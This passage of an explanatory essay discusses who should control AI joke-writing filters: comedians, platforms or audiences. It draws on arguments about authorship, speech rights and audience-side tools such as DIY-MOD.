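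Checking the claim would create other problems. An established stand-up can show a festival listing, but a beginner who has done one open-mic night has no proof. Requiring proof that she belongs to the group she is joking about would be worse, because she would have to give a company evidence of her disability or sexuality to get help with a joke.

Most of these settings also favour people with technical skill. Mirowski and Mathewson could build AI shows partly because they are AI researchers as well as performers. A typical stand-up has no developer account and doesn't want to learn about thresholds. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but setting a threshold or running a policy model takes programming.

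Written policies could narrow this gap because people can share them. If one theatre company writes and tests a good policy for deaf comedy, a developer can build it into an app with a single button, and other comedians can use it without reading it. Those comedians would again depend on someone else's judgement, but they could at least choose whose policy to use.

### What happens after the joke leaves the app

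A private filter setting doesn't affect moderation on the platforms where comedians post their clips. Meta removed the drag performer's "faggy martyr" caption although a person had apparently written every word. A comedian who sets her own filter to allow a reclaimed slur can still lose the post and any bookings it might have brought.

Platforms can also leave a post up but stop recommending it, and the comedian may not know that this has happened. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that making a post very hard to see needs justification just as removing it does, because most people speak in order to be heard. Brown accepts that nobody is owed a large audience, and a low view count may simply mean that the joke was weak.

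The philosophers Fisher, Howard and Kira, whom Brown discusses, think that platforms should judge AI-generated posts by the same rules as any others. That seems right for jokes, since an insult hurts as much whether a person or an AI wrote it. Under this approach, a comedian can't defend a post by pointing out that the chatbot's filter approved it.

This objection weakens the case for private settings but doesn't defeat it. Plenty of comedy never goes online, and comedians write for the stage before they cut anything into clips. A filter that applied Instagram's standards to every draft would also impose them on material for live shows, which Instagram doesn't moderate.

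### Whose joke it is

One argument for giving writers control over the filter is that the jokes are their own work. If a comedian directs the chatbot, rewrites its draft and performs the joke under her own name, blocking the draft looks more like interfering with her speech than with the chatbot's.

Fisher disagrees in part. She argues that users of language models don't control the text enough to be its sole authors. They write the prompt, but the model makes many of the small decisions about wording. She concludes that AI-generated text lacks the expressive value of human writing and should be labelled. Her point is stronger for jokes than for a letter to the council, because changing one word can ruin a joke.

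But Fisher makes an exception for text that a person adopts as her own, for instance by pasting it into a post. The text then counts as her speech and gets its value from her autonomy. Brown replies that the exception may leave the rule with almost nothing to cover, because almost anyone who publishes AI-generated material, including the maker of a deepfake, could be said to have adopted it.

Performing a chatbot's line on stage is a clearer case of adopting its words than pasting them is. The comedian picks one line out of thirty, changes the ending, tries it on a small crowd and performs it for an audience that can boo. If a joke about deaf people goes badly, the comedian can lose a booking. Brown points out that people can endorse or reject their words on reflection, and doubts that AI systems can. He also describes Butlin and Viebahn's argument that a chatbot can't make assertions because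 nobody can meaningfully punish it for being wrong.

The argument has a gap, though, because the filter acts on the comedian's request, before there is a draft for her to adopt. She can truthfully say that she directs the work, but Fisher's doubts about control apply at exactly that stage. The argument works better for a second draft, when she brings her own joke and wants help with it, and OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text already favours her there.

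She could also appeal to a right to receive information. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that restricting speech that people want to hear needs justification, even when the speaker has no rights. He relies on a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist affected the people who had hoped to listen to him. On this view, a law against chatbots writing jokes about religion would wrong their users even though chatbots have no rights.

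Such rights mainly restrain governments, however, and the filters that comedians complain about belong to companies. Comedians therefore have a weak legal argument against a clumsy filter, even though their moral argument is fair. American companies may also have speech rights of their own, which would weaken the legal argument further. In 2024 the Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show. Brown thinks the same arguably applies to an AI company that stops its chatbot from producing certain kinds of speech, though he notes that users may not see a filter as expressing anything.

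Even as a moral argument, "it's my speech" establishes who is responsible for a joke, not whether the joke is harmless. The people who posted racist clips for money had also adopted those clips as their own speech.

### Filtering for the audience

Another approach is to let writers produce what they like and let the audience control the filter. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) criticise the assumption that one boundary can define harm for everybody. One woman they interviewed was distressed by a friend's pregnancy announcement after her own miscarriage. No platform would ban such a post, and she could avoid similar posts only by unfollowing the friend or staying off the platform.

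DIY-MOD is a browser extension that lets users describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid. It looks for matching posts and changes only the upsetting part, for example by blurring a passage, rewriting it or turning a photograph of food into an impressionist painting. It marks everything it has altered. In its developers' two user studies, the extension gave people a greater sense of control and safety, and let them take part in communities they previously had to avoid.

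The extension wasn't designed for comedy, but a deaf viewer tired of jokes about deafness could use something similar without changing what the comedian's fans see. Like any other filter, it would have difficulty telling a reclaimed insult from a hostile one. A mistake would do less harm, though, because it would affect only one person, who could see the mark and change the instruction.

Comedians might still object to the rewriting. Some of them complained that chatbots gave them jokes with the insult replaced by something gentler, and now such jokes would appear under their names. Blurring the joke would be more honest than rewriting it. Some requests would also be very broad. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder who found any political content distressing, and a filter that met his needs would remove most satire.

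Existing services offer weaker versions of this control. Users of the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky can choose among providers with different rules, but Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that someone else still defines the categories and thresholds. The tool Shinigami Eyes shows community labels that mark online spaces as welcoming or hostile to certain marginalised groups. Such a label could give a filter information about the speaker that is missing from the text of a joke.

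Audience-side filtering helps people avoid jokes that hurt them, but it doesn't prevent the effect on prejudiced listeners that Ford and Ferguson described, because those listeners have no reason to filter out jokes they enjoy. A Muslim woman could hide all burqa jokes from her own screen and still work for a manager who had laughed at them.
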